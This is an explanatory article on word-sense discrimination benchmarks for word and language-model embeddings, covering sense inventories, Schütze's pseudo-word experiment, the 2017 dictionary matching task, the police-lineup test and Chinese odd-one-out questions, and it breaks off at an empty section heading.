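# Word-sense discrimination benchmarks for language-model representations

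## What word senses are and how an embedding can be tested for them

Many common words have more than one meaning. "Bank" can mean the edge of a river or a firm that holds deposits, and readers use the rest of the sentence to tell which is meant. A word sense is one of these meanings, as listed in a dictionary or similar resource. Language models turn each word of a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. A word-sense discrimination benchmark tests whether these vectors keep a word's senses apart. It uses several sentences that contain the same target word, and the task is to identify which uses share a sense.

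### Senses and the lists they come from

In homonymy, one form has unrelated meanings, such as "bank" for a riverside and for a financial firm. In polysemy, one word has related meanings, such as the mouth of a person and the mouth of a river. "Bank" is also polysemous because it can mean either the firm or the building it occupies. Computational work often ignores the difference between homonymy and polysemy. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, calls any word with more than one sense polysemous.

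A sense inventory is a fixed list of a word's senses, and its granularity is how finely it divides the word's meaning. *One Representation per Word* (Kober, Weeds and colleagues, 2017) counts five senses of the noun "bank" in the Oxford dictionary and ten in WordNet 3.0. WordNet's ten include the slope beside the water, the financial institution, the building where it does business, a row of switches and the tilt of an aircraft in a turn. In the sentence "She walked into the bank and closed her account," a coarse inventory offers only one suitable label for "bank". With WordNet, an annotator has to choose between the building and the institution, although both fit. Linguists dispute where one sense ends and the next begins, so a test depends on the judgment of whoever wrote its inventory.

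WordNet is a database of English that Miller's group at Princeton built for computer programs to use. Its unit is the synset, a set of words that can replace one another in some context. "Board" shares one synset with "plank", which can replace it in a sentence about nailing a board across an entrance, and another with "committee", which can replace it in a sentence about a board announcing a dividend. Version 3.0 has 117,659 synsets, according to openSUSE's *wnstats* manual page. Most of its nouns have only one sense, and the 15,935 with multiple senses have 2.79 on average, so "bank" has unusually many.

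To turn a sense inventory into test items, someone has to label words in real sentences with their senses. The best-known English collection of this kind is SemCor. *A Semantic Concordance* (Miller, Leacock and colleagues, 1993) describes how it was labelled. The text came from the Brown Corpus, a million words of American writing from many genres. Annotators used a program called ConText, which stopped at each noun, verb, adjective and adverb and displayed that word's synsets. For "horse", in a sentence about a horse and men who were saved, the program listed a sawhorse, a chess piece, a gymnastic apparatus, heroin and the animal, and the annotator chose the animal. When no synset fitted, the annotator left a comment, and the lexicographers revised WordNet. According to Sketch Engine's *SemCor* page, the finished corpus covers 352 Brown texts with labels from WordNet 1.6, which Rada Mihalcea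 later mapped automatically to WordNet 3.0.

Ide and Véronis (1998) split the general problem into two steps: determining the senses of a word, then assigning each use to one of them. Word-sense disambiguation (WSD) usually takes the senses from an inventory and does only the second step. Sense discrimination requires only deciding which uses share a sense, without naming that sense. Schütze points out in *Automatic Word Sense Discrimination* (1998) that this makes it easier than disambiguation and removes the need for an outside source of definitions. Word-sense induction groups uses without a given list of senses, so the number of groups isn't fixed in advance. Researchers still set this task for current models.

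### One vector per word, one vector per use

A static embedding gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Word2vec, from 2013, is the standard example. Kober and colleagues describe the vector of an ambiguous word as a weighted average of all the meanings it had in the training text. Schütze's example is "suit", whose vector falls between those of legal and clothing words. Such a vector cannot by itself distinguish two uses of a word, so any test of static embeddings has to supply the context separately, for instance by adding up the vectors of the neighbouring words.

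A contextual embedding is a vector for one occurrence of a word. The language model starts with a static vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer updates that vector with information from other tokens. Researchers can read the vector after any layer. *ICA Lens* (2026) followed four uses of "bank" in a short paragraph through GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with twelve layers. The four vectors were identical at the input, where they depend only on the token. In later layers they separated into different mixtures of components, some of which related to finance and companies.

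In a bidirectional model such as BERT, the vector for a word draws on the text before and after it. In a decoder-only model such as GPT or Llama, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) includes the test sentences "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". In a decoder-only model, the vector at "bank" is the same in both sentences at every layer, because the text up to that point is the same. Only the vectors of later tokens can reflect the difference in sense.

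A decoder-only model may score low only because the clue to a word's sense came after the word. Comparisons between designs need the same caution. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports stronger sense separation in BERT and ELECTRA than in GPT-2. This is consistent with the fact that BERT and ELECTRA use context on both sides of a word, while GPT-2 uses only the context before it, but their training also differed.

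Most tests compare vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|},\qquad \|\mathbf{a}\|=\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2+\dots+a_n^2}$$

The top half of the fraction is the dot product, written **a**·**b**, and ‖**a**‖ is the length of **a**. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance is one minus this value. The main alternative is Euclidean distance, the straight line between the two points:

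$$d(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \|\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Schütze gives a toy example with two dimensions, which count how often a word occurs near "legal" and near "clothes". "Judge" is (300, 75) and "robe" is (133, 200). Their cosine is about 0.74 and their Euclidean distance is about 209. If "judge" were twice as frequent but occurred near the two words in the same proportions, its vector would be (600, 150). The cosine would stay the same, but the distance would rise to about 470. Cosine ignores vector length, which is why it is popular for word vectors. For vectors of length 1, both measures give the same ranking, since the squared Euclidean distance equals 2(1 − cos).

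Scott and colleagues review evidence that contextual embeddings can cluster in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated tokens have a high cosine similarity, and that a few dimensions can dominate the calculation. A cosine of 0.9 may therefore mean little on its own. A test based on picking the closest of several options is less affected by these problems than one that treats two uses as "the same" above a fixed threshold, because it needs only the order of the similarities.

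### The common recipe, and what a high score can support

Nearly all the tests follow the same procedure. Researchers start with sentences in which the sense of the target word is labeled, and sample questions from them. The task may be to judge whether two uses have the same sense, match a sentence with one of several others, or find the odd one out in a set. Researchers then extract a vector for each use of the word and apply a decision rule, such as "choose the option with the highest cosine". Finally, they compare the accuracy with chance, which is 50% for a balanced yes-or-no question and 25% for four equally likely options.

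*CoRe* (2026), a paper on training representations for both understanding and generation, includes a small test of this kind that uses image captions and six ambiguous words: "plate", "pitcher", "trunk", "glasses", "apple" and "mouse". For each use of a word, the test finds the nearest other use by cosine similarity and checks whether both have the same sense. Five of the words have two senses and "trunk" has three, so guessing would score 47% on average. One text encoder scored 97.9%.

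The way the captions were labelled could explain this near-perfect score. A caption counted as an example of a sense only if it contained cue words for that sense and none for the others. For example, a "trunk" caption containing "elephant" was labelled as being about an elephant's trunk. Any vector that absorbed a trace of the neighbouring word "elephant" would then give the right answer, whether or not it represented a meaning of "trunk". This is a confound, something other than sense that differs between right and wrong answers and can produce the score. *CoRe* acknowledges this and treats only the comparison between training methods as informative, not the absolute score.

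Suppose there were no confound. A high score could still tempt people to three different conclusions, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that **the vectors contain sense information**, meaning that someone with the right tool could recover the sense from them. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors. Probes can succeed for bad reasons, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, lists some. A probe may rely on a property that merely accompanies the one of interest, as word frequency accompanies part of speech, and a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

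Another possible conclusion is that **distance between vectors reflects sense**, so that uses with the same sense lie closer together than uses with different senses. A nearest-neighbour test checks this directly and needs no trained classifier. If distance separates the senses, the vectors must contain information about sense. But a poor cosine score is weak evidence that a model has failed to tell two senses apart, because sense might occupy a few directions out of a thousand while topic, grammar and position fill the rest. A probe could then find a distinction that a cosine over the whole vector misses. Something like this seems to happen in practice. In the three decoder-only models that Scott and colleagues examined, the vectors for one word in two contexts moved partly back together in the late layers, where the models' next-word predictions differed most.

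People usually want to know whether the model uses the information when it produces its output. Neither a probe nor a distance can establish this, because later layers may not use what an observer can read from the vectors. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) takes this point from Elazar and colleagues, who in 2021 proposed removing from the vectors the directions that carry a property, letting the model continue, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Their control removes the same number of directions at random, since deleting part of a vector may do damage whatever that part encoded. Another intervention, activation patching, copies the vector from one sentence into the model's processing of another and checks whether the predictions change accordingly. Most discrimination benchmarks include no intervention, so their scores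 measure only what the vectors contain or how far apart they are, and a claim about use needs other evidence.

### Scoring discrimination before there was a benchmark

Schütze's 1998 experiment already had most of the steps now used to test embeddings for word senses, and one of the main problems with such tests. It represented each use of an ambiguous word by the sum of the vectors of the words around it. Each vector recorded which words its own word tended to occur with in 60.5 million words of *New York Times* newswire. The method grouped these sums into clusters, treated each cluster as a sense, and assigned each new use to the cluster with the closest centre. Schütze set aside two other months of newswire for testing.

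The test covered 20 words. Ten were ordinary ambiguous words, including "capital", "plant", "suit" and "train", and Schütze labelled up to 200 uses of each by hand. The other ten were pseudo-words, which need no hand labelling. A pseudo-word replaces every occurrence of two unrelated words, so "banana" and "door" might both become "banana/door". The method must then work out which word was originally in each place, and the original text gives the correct answers. Schütze made the ten pseudo-words from two-word phrases, such as "heart disease" and "reserve board", because a phrase is less likely than a single word to be ambiguous.

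Average accuracy over the 20 words ranged from 72% to 91%, depending on the features and the number of clusters. With features from the whole corpus and two clusters, the method scored 98.6% on pseudo-words but only 80.8% on real ones. Always guessing the more common sense would have scored about 64% on the real words, although Schütze argues that 50% is the fairer baseline for a method that uses no labels.

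The artificial words were much easier partly because their halves came from different topics. "Heart disease" appears in medical news and "reserve board" in financial news, and the method could use only topic. It did badly on only one pseudo-word, "wide range/consulting firm", and a wide range of something can appear in an article about anything. Some real senses are just as hard to tie to a topic, such as "train" in the sense of teaching, since people can train for almost any activity. So the 98.6% reflects in good part the method's ability to tell medicine from finance, and a benchmark whose senses line up neatly with topics will similarly overstate how well a model distinguishes senses.

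Later evaluations moved to shared data, but scoring a system's clusters against hand-labelled senses was difficult. Agirre and Soroa (2007), in *Semeval-2007 Task 02*, ran a competition on 100 words and used an F-score, which balances how pure the clusters are against how completely they gather each sense. No system beat the trivial baseline of putting every use of a word in a single cluster, which scored 78.9%.

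*SemEval-2010 Task 14* (Manandhar, Klapaftis and colleagues, 2010) scored 26 systems with two other measures. V-measure combines homogeneity (each cluster holds one sense) with completeness (each sense stays in one cluster). Putting every use in a single cluster is perfectly complete but not at all homogeneous, so it scores 0. The paired F-score measures how accurately a system groups or separates each pair of uses, and the single-cluster answer had the highest score, 63.5%. Hermit, the system with the best V-measure, produced nearly 11 clusters per word where the labels had about 4 senses, and its paired F-score was below that of random assignment. V-measure favoured splitting uses into many clusters while the paired F-score favoured lumping them together, and the organisers concluded that the field lacked an unbiased way to score clusters.

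A question with a fixed set of answers avoids this difficulty because the system no longer determines the number of groups. Kober and colleagues argued that the lack of a benchmark task had held back work on discrimination, and they chose this format and scored it by plain accuracy.

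## Picking the sentence that matches: the dictionary task of 2017

Kober and colleagues built each question from one target sentence and two to five options. All the sentences contain the same ambiguous word, and exactly one option uses it in the same sense as the target sentence. Their example is the adjective "black", shown here with shortened sentences:

| | Dictionary sense of "black" | Sentence |
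|---|---|---|
| Target | full of anger or hatred | "... rebut the Democrats' black smear campaign ..." |
| Option 1 | full of anger or hatred | "... free from all of the evil and black hatred ..." |
| Option 2 | gloomy, very depressed | "I've been in a black mood since September 2001 ..." |
| Option 3 | treating tragic situations as comedy | "... has one hell of a black sense of humour." |
| Option 4 | served without milk | "... a steaming mug of hot, black coffee." |

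Option 1 is correct. The two matching sentences can be about different things, as they are here, as long as the word has the same sense in both. The answer also depends heavily on how the dictionary divides senses. A reader might feel that a black mood is as close to black hatred as a smear campaign is, but the dictionary lists gloom as a separate sense.

### Building the questions

The sentences came from the Oxford and Collins dictionaries and from SemCor. Kober and colleagues chose dictionaries because lexicographers pick examples that illustrate one sense unambiguously and usually aren't tied to a specialist subject. Using dictionaries also let them avoid similarity ratings from the public, which can be noisy. In an earlier dataset, Stanford Contextual Word Similarity, the standard deviation of each pair's ratings averaged about 3 on a ten-point scale.

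A drawback of the clean examples is that the surrounding words probably make the target word's sense easier to identify than they would in a newspaper or a novel, because the sentences were written to make that sense obvious.

To build the four-sense version, for example, Kober and colleagues took words with at least four senses and at least two example sentences for each. They drew four senses at random and made one of them the target sense. They used one of its sentences as the target and another as the correct option, then took one wrong option from each of the other three senses. Because the senses are drawn at random, a system can't score well by always guessing a word's most common sense, which can account for most of its uses in ordinary text.

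The task's construction also leaves a question's difficulty to chance. A two-sense question about "black" might contrast the hatred sense with the coffee sense, which is easy, or with the gloom sense, which is harder. The construction doesn't separate homonyms from words with closely related senses.

The test set has 3,848 questions, about half of them on nouns:

| Test questions | 2 senses | 3 senses | 4 senses | 5 senses |
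|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 209 | 170 | 137 | 115 |
| Nouns | 618 | 499 | 412 | 345 |
| Verbs | 438 | 354 | 295 | 256 |

A smaller development set, used for tuning, has groups ranging from 28 five-sense adjectives to 170 two-sense nouns. Some of the test groups are also small, so small differences between models on adjectives mean little. At an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way with 115 questions and about four with 618.

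### Adding up the neighbours

The method needs no training on the task. It reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "banks" becomes "bank", and drops stop words such as "the" and "of". It then takes the nearest one, two or four remaining words on each side of the target word. With a window of two, the neighbours of "black" in the target sentence are "rebut", "Democrats", "smear" and "campaign". In option 4 they are only "mug", "hot" and "coffee", because the sentence ends after "coffee".

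Next, it looks up a static embedding for each of these words and adds them all to the embedding of "black". If **w** is the vector of the target word, **c**₀ the sum of its neighbours' vectors in the target sentence and **c**ᵢ the corresponding sum in option *i*, the method chooses the option with the highest value of

$$\cos(\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{c}_0,\ \mathbf{w}+\mathbf{c}_i)$$

Kober and colleagues also tried multiplying the vectors number by number instead of adding them, and it did very badly.

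They ran the method with three sets of vectors. Word2vec learns a word's vector from the words near it in a text. Dep2vec is a variant by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg that uses grammatically linked words instead, such as a verb and its object. SENSEMBED has a separate vector for each sense of a word.

One baseline picked an option at random. The other, word overlap, chose the option that shared the most neighbouring words with the target sentence and broke ties at random. It uses no vectors or other representation of meaning. In the "black" question, no option shares a neighbouring word with the target, so word overlap also picked at random.

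These are the accuracies for nouns with four neighbours on each side:

| | 2 senses | 3 senses | 4 senses | 5 senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Word overlap | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| word2vec | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| dep2vec | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| SENSEMBED | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The random row records actual guesses, so it differs a little from the chance levels of 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20. The guesses scored only 0.14 on five-sense adjectives, so chance level is the safer comparison.

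Word2vec answers 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing, but word overlap gets 45%. For word overlap to score that far above chance, at least three in ten questions must contain a helpful shared word. Kober and colleagues suggest an explanation from David Yarowsky's 1993 work, that a word tends to keep the same sense whenever it appears beside the same neighbour. Two sentences containing "black coffee", for example, almost certainly use "black" the same way. Dictionaries may strengthen the effect, since lexicographers often illustrate a sense with phrases in which it typically occurs.

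Word2vec's lead over word overlap is therefore the more informative figure, and for five-sense nouns it is 12 points. The lead on nouns was statistically significant for every window size and number of senses. The results for adjectives were weaker. With four neighbours on each side, word2vec scored 0.71 on two-sense adjectives and word overlap scored 0.67, which isn't a significant difference.

Both methods scored higher with more neighbouring words. On five-sense nouns, widening the window from one word on each side to four raised word2vec's score from 0.44 to 0.57 and word overlap's from 0.34 to 0.45.

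Kober and colleagues also checked whether the frequency of the target word mattered. Their words run from "be", with about 1.8 million occurrences in Wikipedia, to "ruffle", with 57. They took equal numbers of two-sense nouns from three frequency bands and used a window of two:

| Occurrences in Wikipedia | Word overlap | word2vec | dep2vec | SENSEMBED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
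| 10,000 to 50,000 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 50,000 or more | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

All the methods did best on the rarest words, even though a model has seen less of them. Kober and colleagues suggest that rarer words have fewer senses, with less subtle differences between them. The word-overlap baseline supports this explanation. It has no vectors whose quality could vary with frequency, but its score still falls by ten points as the words get more common, so the questions themselves must get harder.

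### One vector per sense did no better

A static embedding blends a word's senses, so giving each sense its own vector ought to help. To build such vectors for *SENSEMBED*, Iacobacci, Pilehvar and Navigli (2015) first ran Babelfy, an automatic disambiguation program, over the English Wikipedia. Babelfy labelled words with senses from BabelNet, an inventory that merges WordNet with Wikipedia and other resources. They kept only the high-confidence labels, which covered a little over half of the content words, and trained word2vec on the result, treating each labelled sense as a separate word. The vectors look sensible. The closest senses to the river "bank" include "upstream", "downstream" and "stream", and those closest to the financial "bank" include "commercial bank" and "trust company".

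On the dictionary task, though, SENSEMBED did about as well as word2vec on adjectives and slightly worse on most of the noun and verb questions, possibly because it had sense labels during training but not during the test. Kober and colleagues therefore labelled the five-sense noun questions with Babelfy and repeated the test. For windows of one, two and four words, SENSEMBED scored 0.45, 0.49 and 0.54 with the labels and 0.43, 0.51 and 0.53 without them. None of these differences is meaningful with 345 questions.

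Kober and colleagues read this as evidence that separate sense vectors are unnecessary. The evidence falls short of that because the labels were Babelfy's guesses. Perfect labels from the same dictionary would make the task trivial, since the target sentence and the correct option would have the same label. The experiment therefore shows that this combination of labels and vectors added nothing, but not whether better labels would have helped.

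The rule for choosing among the sense vectors may also be part of the problem. Kober and colleagues had no labels, so they used the "closest sense" strategy, which tries the word's sense vectors and keeps whichever choice makes the two contexts most alike. This strategy can use the same sense of "black" for the smear campaign and for the coffee, in which case the sense vector tells the options apart no better than a single vector for the whole word would.

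The closest-sense rule went wrong in another experiment in the same paper, which compared models' similarity scores for pairs of short phrases with human ratings. For "wave hand" and "leave company", the rule gave a cosine of 0.42. When Kober and colleagues chose the senses by hand, the cosine dropped to 0.08. Over the whole phrase test, SENSEMBED's scores under this rule had an average correlation of 0.37 with the human ratings, compared with 0.46 for word2vec's scores.

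Sense vectors had done well on earlier word-similarity tests, but Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2018), in *Coming to Your Senses*, give a reason to discount those results. They assigned the uses of each word to "senses" at random, trained a vector for each, and averaged the similarities. On the Stanford dataset the score rose from 65.7 to 67.3, about as much as published sense models had gained. They also shuffled the sense labels in two published models, neither of them SENSEMBED, and the gains stayed the same size. They attribute the gains to a statistical effect, in which splitting a word's uses into several samples and averaging over them gives a less biased estimate of similarity, whatever the samples contain.

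### Where the accuracy comes from

Word2vec has only one vector for "black", and the method adds it to the sums for the target sentence and every option, so all the differences between the options come from the neighbouring words. Without those words, every option would have a cosine of exactly 1 with the target sentence, and the method could only choose at random.

Multiplying out the top half of the cosine shows what remains for the target word's vector to do:

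$$(\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{c}_0)\cdot(\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{c}_i)=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}_0+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}_i+\mathbf{c}_0\cdot\mathbf{c}_i$$

The terms **w**·**w** and **w**·**c**₀ are the same for every option. **w**·**c**ᵢ varies between options but does not depend on what the target sentence is about. It favours options whose neighbouring words typically appear with the word, which will often mean its most common sense, but because the senses are drawn at random, such options are right no more often than others. Only **c**₀·**c**ᵢ compares the two contexts, and it does not contain **w**. The denominator of the cosine adjusts for the lengths of the sums, so **w** can still change a close decision, but it cannot show which sense the target sentence uses. With Euclidean distance, **w** would cancel out, because (**w** + **c**₀) − (**w** + **c**ᵢ) = **c**₀ −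 **c**ᵢ.

An accuracy of 73% or 57% is therefore evidence about the neighbouring words, not about whether word2vec's vector for a word separates the word's senses. The vectors of "smear" and "campaign" may lie closer to those of "evil" and "hatred" than to those of "mug" and "coffee", which would be enough to answer the question. Capturing this relatedness is an achievement of word2vec, and it explains how the method can beat word overlap, which counts only identical words. One could test this argument by leaving the target word out of the sums and seeing whether the accuracy changed, but Kober and colleagues report no such test.

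Surrounding words can also raise scores on tasks that compare pairs of sentences. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018), in *WiC*, point out that an embedding that ignores context can do no better than chance when both sentences contain the same target word. Yet averaging the word2vec vectors of all the words in each sentence scored 61.0% on their two-way task, not far below the 63.8% of their best model, BERT-large. A contextual model does change the target word's vector from sentence to sentence, but its score can still come mostly from the surrounding words. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, found that BERT did well on several such tasks with the target word hidden.

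### Does adding vectors disambiguate a word?

Kober and colleagues instead argue, based on their scores, that composition (combining a word's vector with those of its neighbours) itself picks out the right sense. The vector for "dry clothes" should keep what "dry" has in common with "clothes" and suppress what it has in common with "weather" or "wine". If so, there is no need to separate the senses beforehand.

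There is a reasonable argument that adding two words' vectors approximates an intersection of their contexts. Word2vec is trained so that a word's vector has a high dot product with the vectors of context words that tend to occur with it. Adding two vectors adds their dot products with each context word, so a context word scores highest if it tends to occur with both words. Kober and colleagues cite work by Ran Tian and others that supports this idea.

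Kober and colleagues also list the nearest neighbours of some summed phrases. For "river bank" these include "creek" and "lake", and for "bank account" they include "accounts" and "citibank". For "rock band" they include "indie rock", and for "desert rock" they include "arid desert". Kober and colleagues say that the word2vec neighbours reflect the intended sense in every case.

But the list doesn't compare each phrase's neighbours with those of its two words taken separately, as a fair test would. "Creek" and "lake" would presumably be close to "river" alone, so their closeness to "river" plus "bank" doesn't show that "bank" has contributed its riverside sense. "Window bar" shows the problem more clearly. Its neighbours are "bar", "window", "windows", "doorway" and "door". All but the first could come from "window", and none suggests a metal rod. "Sandwich bar" is better evidence for composition,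 since "restaurant" and "diner" fit a place that serves food more closely than they fit a sandwich.

Composition may well work as Kober and colleagues describe. The vector of "bank" can affect a search for the nearest words in a whole vocabulary, because some words are close to it and others are not, but their benchmark removes that effect by putting "bank" in every option. The results show that a sum of word vectors summarizes a context well and that contexts are a good guide to senses. The accuracies can't show whether the sum has also selected one meaning from the word's own vector.

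### The police lineup

A slightly earlier test, from *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016), contains no sentences. It examines whether a word's senses can be recovered from its single static vector. Kober and colleagues cite this work to support their own interpretation.

Arora and colleagues' central claim is that an ambiguous word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words. In one check, they merged words into pseudo-words like Schütze's, trained a vector for each pseudo-word, and compared it with the weighted sum their theory predicted. The cosine between the two was as high as 0.9 when they merged few words, and above 0.7 when they replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

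To go the other way, from the sum back to its parts, they used sparse coding. This looks for a fixed set of vectors, which they call atoms of discourse, such that each word's vector is close to a weighted sum of only a few:

$$\mathbf{v}_w \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_{w,j}\,\mathbf{A}_j,\qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the weights } \alpha_{w,j} \text{ different from zero}$$

The final setup used about 2,000 atoms, with at most five per word. Allowing more atoms per word forces some of the weights to be small, and small weights are hard to tell from noise. Sparse autoencoders later applied a similar idea to the internal vectors of language models.

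One can see what an atom represents by listing the words closest to it. The five atoms for "spring" were near these words:

- "beginning", "months" and "year"
- "dampers", "brakes" and "suspension"
- "flower", "flowering" and "lilies"
- "creek", "brook" and "river"
- "humid", "winters" and "summers"

For "spring", the metal coil and the source of water each have one atom, and the season has two or three. Four of the atoms for "tie" cover clothing, cables and two kinds of sports result. The fifth relates to opera singers. Arora and colleagues count it as a mistake and say such mistakes are common in the last atom or two.

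On the SemEval-2010 clustering task, the F-score and the V-measure again moved in opposite directions as the number of clusters grew. Arora and colleagues therefore devised a simpler test, the police lineup, which people could also take. It covers 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses from WordNet. College students described each sense with eight related words taken from dictionary definitions and examples. Each question gives an ambiguous word and a set of these descriptions, and the system has to pick out the ones that match the word's senses. The rest are decoys, which describe senses of other words. For "bat", one correct description includes "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave", another includes "ball" and "cricket", and a third includes "wink" and "eyes". One decoy includes "court" and "lawyer", and another includes "shoelaces" and "rope".

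The system takes the atoms for "bat" and its inflected forms, and scores each description by its closeness to an atom plus its closeness to the vector of "bat". It subtracts the description's average closeness to all atoms and all words, so that very general descriptions don't always score highest. The system keeps the two best descriptions for each atom, then returns the few with the highest scores.

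When each question had 20 descriptions and the system returned four answers, 65% of its answers were true senses (precision), and it found 75% of all the true senses (recall). Picking four at random would give about 18% precision and 20% recall. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English, but had used or studied it for seven to ten years, did about as well as the system.

This test provides no context, so it is much better evidence than the dictionary task that a single static vector contains several senses. But it doesn't show that a system can discriminate between those senses. All the decoys belong to other words, so a system can reject "court" and "lawyer" because they are unrelated to any kind of bat. It only has to recognize that the animal and the cricket bat both go with "bat", not that they are different senses. The score also includes plain closeness to the vector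 of "bat", so part of the success may not depend on the atoms.

Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, later tested the contents of static vectors more directly. They argue that disambiguation tests conflate the information in a word's vector with a model's ability to extract it using context. To isolate the vector, they trained embeddings on Wikipedia, where links show what a noun refers to, and sorted the nouns' meanings into 34 classes, such as food and organization ("apple" belongs to both). They then trained classifiers to predict a word's classes from its vector alone.

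The best classifier had an F-score of about 0.80 on ordinary word vectors, compared with 0.27 for random guessing. But it missed many rarer meanings, and its success rate dropped sharply for those that made up less than 30% of a word's uses. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues built each word's vector by adding its sense vectors with equal weights, the score rose to 0.84. This suggests that a single vector can hold several senses, but ordinary training weights the common ones so heavily that a rare one is hard to recover.

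## Finding the odd sentence out of four: C-SEM and a converted Chinese dictionary

An odd-one-out question has four sentences that contain the same word. Three use it in the same sense, and the goal is to find the fourth. In the 2017 dictionary task, which tested static embeddings, the goal is instead to find the match for a target sentence. In 2025, researchers used two sets of Chinese odd-one-out questions to compare contextual embeddings, most of them from decoder-only models.

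### Two sets of questions

C-SEM is part of *FlagEval*, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's set of tools for evaluating AI models. The first version of C-SEM has four parts: two on relationships between meanings, one on figures of speech and one on ambiguous words. The part on ambiguous words, Sentence Level Polysemous Words Classification (SLPWC), has 300 questions, each about a different word. Each question asks which of four sentences uses the word differently from the others, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

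*Retrieval Backward Attention without Additional Training* (Duan, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses the models' vectors instead of their written replies to answer these questions. It also creates a second set of questions from the word-sense disambiguation dataset in *Construction of a Modern Chinese Word Sense Dataset Based on Online Dictionaries* (Yan, Zhang and Li, 2023).

Yan and colleagues needed a sense inventory they could publish freely, and online dictionaries differ in how many senses they list for a word. For 冲突 ("conflict"), Baidu's dictionary lists one sense, the online Xinhua dictionary three and the website Zdic four. Yan and colleagues merged Xinhua and Zdic automatically, adding each Zdic definition unless its wording was more than 85% similar to one already in the merged list.

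They then took frequent words with different numbers of senses, and two experts removed those with only one sense still in common use. The sentences came from the *People's Daily*, another edited corpus and the web. Two students labelled each sentence, and a reviewer decided when they disagreed. The result is 19,082 sentences for 1,023 words, covering 3,790 of the words' 4,831 listed senses.

Duan and colleagues converted this dataset by randomly drawing four sentences for each question, three that use a word in one sense and one that uses it in another.

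### Choosing the sentence farthest from the rest

For each of the four sentences, Duan and colleagues take the model's final-layer vector for the target word, although another layer may separate senses better. They add up each vector's distances to the other three and choose the sentence with the largest total. The distance can be cosine or Euclidean, and their main word-level results use Euclidean.

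Call the odd use *x* and the three uses with the same sense *a*, *b* and *c*. The totals for *x* and *a* are

$$S(x)=d(x,a)+d(x,b)+d(x,c),\qquad S(a)=d(x,a)+d(a,b)+d(a,c)$$

The distance between *x* and *a* is in both totals, so it cancels when we compare them. The same happens with *b* and *c*. The rule therefore picks *x* exactly when all three of these conditions hold:

$$\begin{aligned} d(x,b)+d(x,c) &> d(a,b)+d(a,c)\\ d(x,a)+d(x,c) &> d(a,b)+d(b,c)\\ d(x,a)+d(x,b) &> d(a,c)+d(b,c) \end{aligned}$$

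Adding the three together and dividing by two gives

$$d(x,a)+d(x,b)+d(x,c) > d(a,b)+d(a,c)+d(b,c)$$

So the odd use must be farther from the others, on average, than they are from one another. This is not sufficient, since it can hold while one of the three conditions fails. Success is certain if every distance from *x* is larger than every distance among the other three.

Choosing the sentence with the largest total distance to the other three is the same as choosing the three sentences that lie closest together. The six distances between the four vectors have a fixed sum, so setting aside the sentence that contributes most to it leaves the smallest remainder.

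Like other rules that compare options, this one depends only on relative distances, so adding the same amount to all six pairwise distances, or doubling them all, doesn't change the answer.

Here is an example in English, with invented distances:

- *x*: "We sat on the grassy bank."
- *a*: "She has an account at the bank."
- *b*: "He got his mortgage from the bank."
- *c*: "They borrowed the money from a bank."

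A second version replaces *c* with a sentence on an unusual topic, "The canoe race had only one sponsor, a bank," in which "bank" still means a financial firm.

| Invented distances | Original *c* (loan) | New *c* (canoe race) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* to *b* | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| *a* to *c* | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| *b* to *c* | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| *x* to *a* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *x* to *b* | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| *x* to *c* | 0.60 | 0.45 |
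| **Total for *x*** | **1.65** | 1.50 |
| **Total for *a*** | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| **Total for *b*** | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| **Total for *c*** | 1.00 | **1.70** |

With the original sentences, the rule correctly chooses the grassy bank. With the canoe race, it wrongly chooses *c*. The third condition fails because 0.50 + 0.55 is less than 0.60 + 0.65. The odd use is still slightly farther from the others on average (0.50, compared with 0.48 among the three financial uses), so a model can separate the senses to some degree and still get the question wrong.

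The error depends on how far the canoe sentence is from the other two financial ones. Its distance from the river sentence is in the totals for both *x* and *c*, so it doesn't affect which of them is picked as the odd one out.

The rule responds to anything that sets one vector apart from the other three, whether that is the word's sense, the topic, the style or the word's position in the sentence. A difference in topic, style or position can cause a wrong answer if it sets apart a same-sense sentence, or a right answer if it happens to set apart the odd one.

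### When the clue comes after the word

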